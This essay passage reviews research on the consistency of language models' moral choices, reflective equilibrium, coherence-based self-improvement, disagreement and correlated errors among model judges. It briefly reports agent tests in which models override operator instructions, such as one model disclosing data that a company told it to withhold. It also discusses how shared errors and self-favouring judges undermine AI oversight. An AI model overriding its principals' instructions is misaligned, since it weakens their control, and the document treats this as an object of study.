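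Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than at least 95% of simulated random choosers. Chance alone would produce about two, so there was probably some real structure in the models' choices. But beating random choice is a much lower standard than having a ranking, and the lowest of the seven scored only 0.33 on an index where 1 means full consistency. Seror notes that the restricted lists may have forced some inconsistencies, and that passing the test does not show moral understanding.

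A model could also be inconsistent because it switches between several rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) asked seven open models which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Across the models, one ranking with random noise couldn't explain such cycles, even when the wording and order stayed the same. A mixture of rankings often predicted unseen choices better. This is compatible with the 13 passes out of 60 for random utility, because a mixture can predict better than a single ranking without fitting exactly.

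Chawla and colleagues found cycles on factual questions too. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but the choices of DeepSeek-R1 14B fitted a mixture of rankings, some of which placed it third and another 41st. City populations form a ranking, and the model knew something about them. So a cycle in moral choices could likewise come from confusion about one or two cases rather than from a failure to weigh anything.

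### Four conditions for a coherent policy

A model can also be unreliable about a single decision, with no ranking involved. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, propose four conditions that an AI agent's decisions should meet whatever values it serves:

- *Verdict stability*: rewording a situation should not change how often the agent chooses an action.
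- *Monotonicity*: as one morally relevant quantity rises, such as the harm at stake, the agent may change its verdict, but it should not go back and forth.
- *Decisiveness*: the agent should not choose as if by a coin flip.
- *Pareto viability*: the agent should not take an option if everyone affected prefers another one and the relevant authorities permit it.

They tested nine models in three scenarios. In the first, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak, and an engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions require a manager's approval. In the second, the agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned one down because of the cost. In the third, a prospective customer asks a financial company's agent about the company's data policies, and the agent has the answer but is supposed to send people a link instead.

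Each scenario had five levels of escalation. The leak, for instance, ranged from a contained breach to one that would poison a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. The researchers wrote five paraphrases for each level and ran every version 100 times. If $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance between the paraphrases' rates at level $j$, after subtracting what chance alone would produce, stability is

$$S=1-\sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\frac{\sigma_j^2}{0.3}}$$

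The 0.3 is the largest possible variance across five paraphrases, reached when two always lead to one verdict and three always lead to the other. If an agent acted in 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of runs under the five paraphrases at every level, it would score about 0.72.

The largest difference between paraphrases was 99 percentage points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at one level of one scenario, where the wording almost completely determined what the model did. This was the most extreme of 135 combinations of model, scenario and level, so it isn't typical, but eight of the nine models had a difference of more than 50 points in at least one combination. These results agree with the earlier rewording studies and extend them to agents that act.

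The models had much less trouble with monotonicity, scoring at least 0.9 in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario. Libert and colleagues combined the four scores into one by multiplying them and taking the fourth root, so a zero on any condition gives a zero overall. The models' averages ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. A model that did well in one scenario sometimes did badly in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 on the leak and 0.21 on the data question. The researchers acknowledge that three scenarios are too few to rank the models.

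### Is it a mistake to be undecided?

Decisiveness was often the lowest score. An agent that acts in half of all runs scores 0, and one that acts in 90% scores 0.64. On the data question, six of the nine models scored below 0.2.

Libert and colleagues reply to the objection that uncertainty is sometimes appropriate. They count an agent that always waits for a human as decisive, and penalise only agents that treat identical situations in opposite ways. This seems a reasonable demand on a company's product, since two customers with the same question should not get opposite treatment by chance.

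Decisiveness is a weaker test for philosophical mistakes. If one action is right and the agent takes it half the time, half of its decisions are wrong. But Libert and colleagues deliberately designed the scenarios so that both actions are morally defensible. If both are permissible, choosing between them at random involves no wrong decision. Requiring decisiveness also conflicts with the random utility model, which allows a chooser to draw on several moral rankings. Wasson and colleagues mention that a model with many users may need to accommodate several sets of moral commitments, and such a model could be indecisive by design.

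### Consistent choices and wrong rankings

If a model fails these tests, at least some of its choices can't have come from a stable ranking, which counts against the claim that it weighs moral values. But any stable ranking would let a model pass. Its choices would be transitive even if it judged wrongs by the length of the sentence describing them.

On the data question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the details almost every time, while in 85% to 90% of runs Kimi K2.6 followed the company's instruction to withhold them. Claude scored 0.81 and Kimi scored 0.80. If only one of these policies is right, one of the models was wrong in most of its runs, and the scores don't show which.

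Researchers can check the parts of a ranking that hardly anyone disputes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which repeats the method of Mazeika and colleagues, tests whether a model prefers saving more people to saving fewer when all of them are from the same country. The test doesn't cover comparisons between countries. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices implied a trade of roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, which almost nobody would defend even if the model applied it consistently.

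## Reflective equilibrium as a test of principles against cases

GPT-4o's exchange rate between American and Japanese lives looks wrong because almost everyone is confident that nationality doesn't change how bad a death is. Philosophers test principles in much the same way, by working out what they imply about particular cases. If an implication seems wrong, they revise either the principle or their judgement about the case. *Reflective equilibrium* is the state they reach when their principles, judgements and background beliefs fit together.

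Nelson Goodman described the procedure in the 1950s as a way to justify rules of inference. John Rawls named it and, in 1971, used it to defend principles of justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

Rawls wanted to start from *considered judgements*, which are made by someone who knows the relevant facts, isn't frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain from the answer. He also excluded hesitant judgements. Critics point out that this last restriction may remove the judgements a person most needs. Someone with far-right views may feel a faint pull towards equality, and if she has to ignore it at the start, she may never discover how much supports it.

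In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, a person fits principles to her initial judgements, making only small corrections. Rawls preferred *wide* reflective equilibrium, which Norman Daniels later developed. In this version, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields, such as psychology. She may revise any judgement, including the ones she started with. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish this process, since it covers every principle and argument that might bear on the question.

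### A principle revised twice

The advice to the medical researcher rests on the principle that death harms only beings with plans. That principle conflicts with the common judgement that a painless death harms a newborn. The model could revise the principle so that death harms only beings that have plans or would develop them if they lived. The revised principle fits the judgement about newborns and still excludes pigs.

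The revised principle implies that a painless death would not harm a woman with a severe intellectual disability who will never make plans but who enjoys music and company. Most people reject that too. The model might revise the principle again so that death harms any being whose future would have been good for it. This fits both cases, but it also implies that death harms a healthy pig. The experiment might still be justified by its benefits to patients, but no longer on the grounds that the pig loses nothing.

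Neither conflict shows which belief is mistaken. A defender of the original principle could say that killing a newborn is wrong because of what it does to the parents, and that the newborn loses nothing. That reply keeps the principle but gives up a judgement that most people hold firmly, and it is harder to extend to a disabled woman who has no family.

A principle's fit with the cases also proves less than it seems to. The model could have added a different clause, saying that death also harms members of any species that typically makes plans. This version gives the same verdicts about the newborn and the woman and still excludes pigs, so narrow equilibrium could end with either version.

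Wide equilibrium would require a reason why an individual's species affects how much it loses by dying. Under Daniels's *independence constraint*, that reason must not rest only on the judgements the principle is supposed to explain. If the only argument for the species clause is that it gives the right answer about the woman, the clause adds no support for the principle.

### Turning the method into a calculation

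Philosophers have long complained that words like "fit" and "equilibrium" are too vague to test. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, responded with a formal model of narrow equilibrium that a computer can run. A topic is a fixed list of sentences and their negations, with known logical links between them. An agent's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts, which may contradict each other indirectly. Her *theory* is a consistent set of sentences from the same list, which serve as principles. The model scores the agent's position in three ways:

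- *Account* measures how well the theory's implications match her commitments.
- *Systematicity* is higher when a few principles imply a lot.
- *Faithfulness* measures how many of her initial commitments she has kept.

If the topic contains $n$ sentences, not counting negations, the scores are

$$A=1-\left(\frac{D}{n}\right)^2,\qquad S=1-\left(\frac{k-1}{m}\right)^2,\qquad F=1-\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^2$$

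Here $D$ counts 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication of the theory that she hasn't accepted. The theory has $k$ principles and $m$ implications (including the principles themselves), and $L$ is the number of initial commitments she has dropped or reversed. In their examples, Beisbart and colleagues combine the scores as

$$Z=0.35A+0.55S+0.10F$$

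Their main example has seven sentences with no content, but its logical pattern fits the dispute about death:

| Claim | If the good-future principle is true | If the plans principle is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Death harms every being with a good future (the good-future principle) | True | False |
| 2. Death harms all beings with plans and no others (the plans principle) | False | True |
| 3. Death harms crows | True | Open |
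| 4. Death harms pigs | True | False |
| 5. Death harms healthy adults | True | True |
| 6. Death does not harm fish | False | True |
| 7. Death does not harm flies | Open | True |

This reading assumes that crows, pigs, adults and fish can have good futures, and that adults make plans but pigs, fish and flies do not. It leaves open whether crows make plans and whether flies have good lives.

Suppose an agent accepts the plans principle but also believes that death harms crows, pigs and adults. Her commitments conflict, because the plans principle implies that death does not harm pigs. Switching to the good-future principle and accepting everything it implies would reverse only one of her four initial commitments, and this option scores 0.998. If she keeps the plans principle, her best option is to reverse her view about pigs and drop her view about crows, which scores 0.992. Under the model,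 she should therefore switch to the good-future principle.

That recommendation depends on her initial opinion about the crows. Without it, adopting either principle would have meant giving up one initial commitment, and both positions would have scored 0.998. The model would then have picked one at random, leaving her conclusion about pigs to chance even though nothing about pigs had changed.

The agent finds the theory that scores best with her current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Her total score can never fall, so the process always ends. Beisbart and colleagues tried 500 random starting points on this topic, and 95% of them led to the highest possible score. In three-quarters of those, the theory also implied all of the agent's commitments and nothing else. When they varied the weights instead, 88% of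 runs reached the highest score.

None of the three scores measures whether a claim is true, so a rising score need not mean progress towards the truth. In an example from Beisbart and colleagues, the agent starts with claims 3 to 7 and no principle. She ends with one principle or the other, depending on a random choice, and the two possible outcomes contradict each other on four of the seven claims. The outcome also depends on the weights, which are themselves a choice. If she ends with the plans principle, she drops her belief about crows only because systematicity counts for more than account. With those two weights exchanged, she would keep it as a second principle.

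### Whether different starting points converge

Later simulations tested whether people who begin with different views would end up agreeing, using the same scoring rules but with more weight on account. They covered 13,000 randomly generated topics, with two agents starting from different random commitments on each. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to a full equilibrium, meaning the highest possible score and a perfect match between theory and commitments. Of those, 77% could lead to only one such equilibrium. But when this was true of both agents on a topic, they reached the same equilibrium in only 27% of cases.

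The agents did move closer together. At the start, 7% of the pairs had compatible views, meaning that someone could accept both sets without contradiction, and 31% did at the end. However, 17% of the pairs that began with compatible views ended in conflict.

In a separate test on 30 topics, the simulations started from every possible set of commitments. On a typical topic, about 870 of these sets led to a full equilibrium, and they ended in only about 22 different positions, so the method rules out a great deal. But on every topic, each sentence was accepted in at least one of those positions and rejected in at least one other.

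If 31% of the final pairs were compatible, at least one position in each of the other 69% must contain a false claim. At least a third of the final positions across all the pairs were therefore partly wrong, even though every one was a full equilibrium. The topics had only seven sentences each and the agents never spoke to each other, so we can infer little about real philosophers from the exact figure. Discussion might help, but Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, found it surprisingly hard to get a simulated community to converge on a small number of equilibria, even when they put many constraints on how its members deliberated.

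### How careful revision can end in error

Random starting points are one thing, but critics have mostly worried about bad ones. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The method starts from judgements that a person holds confidently and makes in good conditions.
2. Such judgements can be badly mistaken.
3. The method gives the person reason to change a judgement only if it conflicts with something else she believes or comes to believe.
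4. If her mistakes support each other, the best-fitting revision may keep them and discard her true beliefs.
5. She can therefore follow the method perfectly and end with a coherent set of false beliefs.

Richard Brandt defended the second premise in 1979, arguing that nobody had given a reason to think a moral claim is more credible when a person believes it more strongly. In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath gave the extreme example of someone who is calm, well informed and disinterested, but still judges that killing people at random is morally required. Rawls's conditions would let that judgement into the process. Peter Singer argues that many ordinary judgements also deserve suspicion because of their origins, and that our horror at pushing the man in front of the trolley is an evolved reaction to violence at close range.

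One reply is that people's starting judgements deserve some initial trust. Catherine Elgin holds that there is a presumption in their favour, and that this ties the final position to something other than its own coherence. The strength of this reply depends on how reliable the starting judgements are. Suppose one principle is right about five cases, a rival is wrong about all five, and a person adopts whichever fits more of her judgements. If each judgement has an independent 70% chance of being right, she will choose the right principle 84% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, she will choose it 32% of the time, so her choice of principle is less reliable than any one of her judgements. Brandt's objection is that we don't know which of these situations we are in.

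Another reply appeals to wide equilibrium. A person who learns about order effects, or accepts Singer's account of the trolley case, can use that knowledge to discount some of her judgements. This partly meets the objection, because she can then correct judgements that agreed with each other perfectly. But the knowledge may be hard to apply. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, philosophers who knew the research on framing were as susceptible to framing as the other philosophers. And the person in Kelly and McGrath's example could accept all of psychology and still see nothing in it that counts against random killing.

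Defenders of reflective equilibrium compare an advocate of random killing to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism, whose bad conclusions don't discredit the scientific method. This comparison gives limited support because other scientists can point to fossils and genes, which exist whatever anyone already believes about evolution, whereas someone correcting the advocate of random killing has mostly other moral judgements to offer.

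Singer also complains that wide equilibrium is close to empty, since its defenders can absorb any criticism by adding it to the list of things to consider. T. M. Scanlon accepts most of this but says the method still forbids declaring a class of judgements justified, or throwing one out, before the process begins. He also does not claim that equilibrium guarantees a good result. In his view, we can accept that someone searched for equilibrium conscientiously without accepting that the resulting principles are justified, or even that the person is justified in holding them.

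The objection is a strong reason not to treat equilibrium as proof that someone has avoided mistakes, but careful defenders don't claim that it is. The objection is much weaker against using the method to find mistakes, because when a principle and a confident judgement conflict, at least one of the beliefs involved is false, however bad the starting points were.

### Training a model as a search for equilibrium

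In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) argues that AI developers have come close to this method without intending to. A model first learns many conflicting human opinions from its training text. Developers then use human ratings to filter its behaviour, write down general principles, test the model on difficult cases, and retrain it. Brophy pays particular attention to Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles.

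The comparison between Constitutional AI and reflective equilibrium breaks down because only reflective equilibrium lets a case count against a principle. As Brophy describes Constitutional AI, the principles are fixed during training, though the model may interpret them flexibly, much as a court can reinterpret a constitution without amending it. If a principle conflicts with a sensible answer, training changes the answer. The model would therefore apply a faulty principle about animals to more and more cases, becoming more consistent as it did.

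Developers can notice the problem and rewrite the principles, but then it is the developers who seek equilibrium, by their own judgements. Brophy therefore recommends making the principles open to revision, and accepts that the parallel has other limits, since models may lack consciousness, emotion and real understanding.

### Coherence as a training objective

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, connect reflective equilibrium to models more directly. They want to explain why language models can sometimes become more accurate without any new feedback. Their answer is that several such methods, including having copies of a model debate each other, look for a set of answers that the original model finds jointly predictable. If the answers are $a_1$ to $a_n$, their *coherence* is

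$$\chi=\log_2 P(a_1)+\log_2 P(a_2\mid a_1)+\dots+\log_2 P(a_n\mid a_1,\dots,a_{n-1})$$

Each term measures how likely an answer is under the model, given the answers before it. There is no separate theory, so a general principle can be one of the answers.

Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with sauces. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to someone putting mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 17.5% to them putting mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Taken separately, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise for burgers (35% to 30%), and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise for fries. But mayonnaise for both is the most probable combination, so it is the most coherent pair of answers. Coherence here measures which opinions tend to go together, which may or may not be related to which opinions are correct.

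There are too many combinations of answers to check them all, so Qiu and colleagues use *Gibbs sampling*. The procedure removes one answer, has the model answer that question again given all its other answers, and repeats this many times. In theory, the order of the answers should not affect their coherence. This is true of an ideal Bayesian reasoner but only roughly true of a language model.

The theory guarantees accuracy only when some of the answers are already known. Suppose that $N$ questions, drawn at random from the full set, have known answers, and that a procedure balances accuracy on those against the coherence of the whole set. Let $b$ be the number of bits the original model would need to encode all the right answers, which is larger the more they surprise it. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

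$$\text{accuracy}\ \ge\ 1-\sqrt{\frac{4b+2\log_2 e+2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

If $b$ is 100 and $\delta$ is 1%, then 10,000 known answers guarantee an accuracy of at least about 80%, and 1,000 guarantee at least about 35%. With fewer than about 416, the guaranteed minimum falls below zero, so it doesn't constrain the accuracy.

The main theorem builds on this result. It shows that for very unlucky outcomes, where $\delta$ is tiny, the guarantee is strongest when the original model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of whatever process generates the right answers. Qiu and colleagues take this as a reason to use a model trained on as much text as possible. They also warn that the method with the best guarantee may not perform best in practice, and that they have not compared coherence with its rivals. Their explanation of why maximising coherence alone can help, without using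 any known answers, is a conjecture.

Qiu and colleagues tested the idea on school mathematics with Llama 3.2 1B, a small model. Over 40 rounds of sampling, its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% on sets of 100 questions, and from about 30% to 40% on separate questions. They also report an average peak of 45.9%, but identifying the best round in each run requires the answers. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model with different prompts, so the procedure may have partly recovered an ability that the initial prompts failed to bring out. In early trials, some runs collapsed into a narrow set of coherent but poor answers. To prevent this, they drew half of the later samples from the model's original context.

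### Coherent but false answers

Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that a model might settle on a coherent but false view, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that its training text already makes most such views improbable. They add that false ideologies usually conflict with something eventually, as the defence of slavery did with the idea of universal human rights.

This reply is much stronger for mathematics than for ethics. Most worked arithmetic in a model's training text is correct, so the most predictable set of answers has a good chance of being right. The model's starting judgements therefore have the initial credibility that Brandt asked about, and an answer key can confirm that credibility. But for a model trained on the writings of a slave-owning society, a defence of slavery might be highly predictable, and each round might increase the model's confidence in it. The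 example of slavery also depends on a new idea from outside, whereas Gibbs sampling only has the model reconsider each answer in light of the others.

Qiu and colleagues also note that if the questions have nothing in common with those whose answers were known in training, the theory's guarantee no longer holds and the loss of accuracy can be arbitrarily large. Conceptual questions have no known answers, so the theory doesn't guarantee that greater coherence will make a model's views on pigs more accurate.

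Their procedure also doesn't require a model to state a principle and defend it against cases. An experimenter could test this by asking a model when death is a harm, giving it cases like the newborn and the disabled woman, and letting it revise its principle or its verdicts until it stops changing them. Repeating this in many separate conversations, with the cases in different orders, would show whether the model settles and whether it reaches the same principle and verdicts each time. If it ended with the good-future principle in some conversations and the plans principle in others, at least some of those conversations would have ended in error, even if each principle fitted its accompanying verdicts well.

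## Disagreement among philosophers and among models

Different people who reach contradictory conclusions can't all be right either. Suppose a group of philosophers choose between several answers, at most one of which can be right. If the largest camp is right, everyone outside it is wrong. If a smaller camp is right, even more people are wrong. So if $s_1$ to $s_k$ are the shares of the group that chose each answer, the minimum error rate is

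$$1-\max(s_1,\dots,s_k)$$

### How many philosophers must be wrong

David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020, and 1,785 people, about 23% of those invited, completed the survey. For each answer, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* list the share who accepted it or leaned towards it, and the share who did so without endorsing any other answer. The formula needs the second figure, because someone who endorses two answers may be right about one of them.

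One question was about Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. People who take one box nearly always leave with the million. But the million is already in the closed box or it isn't, so taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more either way. A review of the essay collection *Newcomb's Problem* quotes Robert Nozick, who popularized the problem in 1969. He found that almost everyone thought the answer was obvious, but they divided almost evenly over what it was, and each half thought the other was being silly.

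Philosophers still divide almost evenly. Of the 1,071 who knew the problem well enough to answer, 38.5% chose only the two-box answer and 30.7% chose only the one-box answer. The rest were undecided, wanted a different answer or objected to the question. Among those who chose exactly one of the listed answers, 44% were one-boxers, so at least 44% of them must be wrong if the problem has a single right answer. The table gives the same calculation for other questions.

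| Question | Chose only this answer | Smallest share wrong | Share wrong if the smallest camp is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes 38.5%, one box 30.7% | 44% | 56% |
| Would you survive a teletransporter that rebuilds you from new matter? | No 39.7%, yes 34.8% | 47% | 53% |
| Is it permissible to eat animals or animal products? | Both 47.1%, only products 23.9%, neither 16.5% | 46% | 81% |
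| Free will | Compatibilism 57.7%, libertarianism 18.2%, no free will 10.6% | 33% | 88% |
| Best ethical theory | Virtue ethics 25.0%, consequentialism 21.4%, deontology 19.7% | 62% | 70% |
| God | Atheism 66.7%, theism 18.6% | 22% | 78% |

These are shares of false answers, and a false answer can come from good reasoning. A philosopher who thinks two-boxing is 55% likely to be right counts in the survey as leaning towards it. If one-boxing is right, her answer is false, but she may have weighed the arguments well.

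The answers also have to exclude one another. Compatibilism holds that people could have free will even if earlier events determine everything they do. A compatibilist could still think that humans lack free will, so the 33% assumes that the compatibilists in the survey think we have it. Other survey questions asked respondents about themselves, so their answers can differ without anyone being wrong. For example, 44.9% would choose immortality and 41.3% would not.

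Questions with no fact of the matter are a harder case. On PhilPapers' *Free will* page, 0.97% of respondents chose the option that there is no fact of the matter, but its unpopularity doesn't make it false. That option is more tempting for the teletransporter. Derek Parfit argued that once we know exactly what happens to the body and the memories, whether the person who steps out is "really" the same one can be an empty question. If he is right, the minimum error rate depends on what the respondents meant. If they meant that there is a fact and that they know it, they were all mistaken, so 47% still holds as a minimum. If they were only reporting how they prefer to use the word "survive", the minimum falls to zero.

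### What each side should believe

A philosopher who learns of such a split has to decide whether to become less confident in her own view. In an example from David Christensen, two friends each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. They have done this many times and are equally reliable, but today one gets $43 and the other $45. On the *conciliatory* view, both should become much less confident. On the *steadfast* view, a person can sometimes keep her original confidence, because if she did the sum correctly, her reasoning still supports her answer despite her friend's mistake.

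Probability theory supports conciliation in this case. If each friend is independently right 90% of the time, only she is right in 9% of cases, only he is right in another 9%, and both are wrong in 1%. Once they know that they disagree, each has only about a 50% chance of being right. If he were right only 70% of the time, her chance would rise to at least 73%.

That calculation depends on a record of past bills, and moral philosophers have no comparable record. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill pigs for research may take a colleague's approval of it as a sign of poor moral judgement, and so deny that the colleague is as reliable as she is. Defenders of conciliation object that she is using the disputed view to dismiss the person who disputes it. But conciliation is also disputed, so by its own standard they should be less confident in it.

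In the survey, 70% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. Even if they are right, every minimum in the table stays the same.

In practice, philosophers seem to keep their views. Among those who answered the survey in both 2009 and 2020, support for most positions changed by less than two percentage points, though some people may have switched in opposite directions. If everyone had conciliated over Newcomb's problem, most would now be undecided. That would have removed the disagreement that shows 44% of them are wrong, without bringing anyone closer to the answer.

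### Ruling out accuracy without an answer key

Disagreement can also reveal errors by *model judges*, language models that grade other models' answers. Suppose two judges mark 100 arguments as sound or unsound and disagree about 30. Exactly one judge is wrong in each disagreement, so together they have made at least 30 errors and can't both be more than 85% accurate.

In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) turns this idea into a general test. The user sets a standard, such as being right about more than half of the sound arguments and more than half of the unsound ones. A program then checks, for every possible number of sound arguments from 0 to 100, whether both judges could meet the standard. If they couldn't for any of these numbers, at least one judge falls short, whatever the right answers are.

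For example, suppose one judge marks 90 of the 100 arguments as sound and the other marks only 20. The lenient judge marked 10 as unsound, so it can have caught more than half of the unsound arguments only if there are fewer than 20 of them, and so more than 80 sound ones. The strict judge marked 20 as sound, so it can have recognised more than half of the sound arguments only if there are fewer than 40. These conditions can't both hold, so at least one judge fails. The test doesn't identify which, because the strict judge fails if 90 arguments are sound and the lenient judge fails if 20 are.

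Corrada-Emmanuel's own example contains a mistake. GPT-4 and a human panel compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing the first answer, the second or a tie for each pair. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that the two graders can't both have been right about more than half of the pairs of each type (first better, second better and tied). But suppose the first answer was really better in six pairs and the second in sixteen, with three ties. The grades are compatible with GPT-4 being right about five, ten and three of these, and the panel about four, sixteen and three, which is more than half of each type for both graders. The votes of other human experts suggest that both graders did fall short, but the grades alone don't prove it. The test is still sound in principle, because a correct search never raises a false alarm.

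The test raises no alarm when judges give the same wrong answers. It also assumes that right answers exist, and Corrada-Emmanuel accepts that an alarm may mean the questions are flawed. A philosopher could supply a proposed answer key, which the program would treat as one more judge. If adding the key set off the alarm, the philosopher might be the one who is wrong.

### What agreement can show

Agreement is harder to interpret than disagreement. If five reasoners answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

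$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

The calculation is the same for a person who tests a principle against five of her own judgements. The table also shows how likely a unanimous answer is to be right if "yes" and "no" were equally likely to begin with.

| Five reasoners | Majority is right | Unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Each right 70% of the time, independently | 84% | 99% |
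| All copying one source that is right 70% of the time | 70% | 70% |
| Each right 40% of the time, independently | 32% | 12% |

Unanimity among the last group is strong evidence that their answer is false. An observer who sees only that five people agree can't tell which row applies. On a conceptual question, nobody can measure how often the reasoners are right. But researchers can use questions with known answers to test whether models have *correlated errors*, meaning they share more errors than they would if they erred independently.

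### Models tend to make the same mistakes

Two accurate models will often agree because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. On the smaller leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On the larger one they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs.

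Random choice is too low a baseline for how often wrong answers should match, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong answers attracts 70% of those who err and the others attract 15% each, two independent reasoners who both err will choose the same answer about 54% of the time. So the models may not have learned their mistakes from a common source. But a tempting wrong answer can distort a vote count just as much as a common source would.

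Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. If $c_{obs}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{exp}$ is how often independent models with their accuracies would agree, their similarity is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}$$

Two models that are each 90% accurate on four-option questions would agree about 81% of the time if they were independent. If they agree 90% of the time, their similarity is about 0.46. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. Models in the more accurate bands were more similar to each other.

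Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of this trend. When a key is wrong, good models will tend to give the same correct answer, and the researchers will count it as a shared error. As models improve, a larger share of their apparent errors comes from such questions.

When Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key, the judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version of the questions. One possible cause, described by Kim and colleagues, is that a judge will mark a mistake as correct if it makes the same mistake itself.

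### A vote on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested how correlated errors affect voting among models. Fifteen models answered 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The most popular answer was right 84.3% of the time, but the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, and that reliability has to come from better models or from giving models legal sources.

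The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models that Manrique and colleagues tested, and its accuracy was almost ten points above the models' average of 74.6%. Gemini did better than the vote, but Manrique and colleagues needed the answer key to learn that it was the best model. Without a key, a person choosing one of these models at random would usually have done worse than the vote.

Correlated errors did make the vote much less accurate than it could have been. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, at least eight would be right on about 98% of questions. Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the models collectively know the answers. But at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of questions, so this is almost no evidence of what the models know.

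One of the hardest questions, on when the criminal law begins to protect life, was close to a conceptual one. None of the 15 models gave the official answer. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to contested doctrine. If the doctrine is contested, the models' shared answers may not have been errors.

### Models marking each other's moral reasoning

Models can also vote on each other's explanations. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) asked 20 models how acceptable people in a given country find things like divorce or abortion. Each model recalled the local norms, reasoned from them and gave a score. The other 19 models then marked its explanations as valid or invalid, and the model's *peer agreement* was the share marked valid.

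Models with higher peer agreement tended to match public opinion better in the World Values Survey, with a correlation of 0.74 across the 20 models. On surveys from the Pew Research Center, the correlation was only 0.39, which could easily be due to chance. There were also clear exceptions, such as o1-mini. Other models approved 76% of its explanations, but its scores fitted the World Values Survey worst.

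Peer agreement indicates good reasoning only if the judges notice other models' mistakes, and here they may often fail to. The models matched opinion much less well in non-Western regions than in Western ones (an average correlation of 0.61, against 0.82), and a judge with the same poor understanding of a region is unlikely to correct another model's account of it. The judges also saw the explanations without the country or topic labels, so they could probably judge coherence better than accuracy.

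Even a perfect correlation would show only that models can recognise good descriptions of public opinion. Correctly reporting how many people in a country condemn divorce does not show whether divorce is wrong.

### Whether convergence between different AIs would indicate truth

In his Forethought essay, Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several different AIs and trusting them on the subjects where they converge, since they should converge if they are getting at the truth. He also describes Carl Shulman's plan to build AIs that reason in different ways, for example one that relies heavily on intuitions about cases and another that gives more weight to simple theories. Developers would find out which AIs do best in areas where answers can be checked, such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask those AIs about philosophy.

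Agreement among AIs is weaker evidence for a claim the more likely they are to agree on it even if it is false. Suppose they would agree on a certain moral claim 80% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. Their agreement should then raise confidence in the claim from 50% to 94%. If something they have in common would lead them to agree on it half the time even if it were false, confidence should rise only to about 62%.

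To explain how an AI without feelings could know that pain is bad, Bentham's Bulldog says in the essay that AIs trained on human data will probably pick up many human intuitions. This may be a good way for them to learn moral truths, but it also means that AIs with very different styles of reasoning could inherit the same human error. Any agreement among them that death harms only beings with plans might just reflect how people have written about animals.

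Shulman's plan could make this worse. It selects the AIs that do best on checkable questions, and both Kim and Goel found that more accurate models share more of their errors. Selecting for accuracy could still be a good idea, since accurate AIs may also be right about more philosophical questions. But when the selected AIs agree, developers shouldn't treat their answers as independent evidence.

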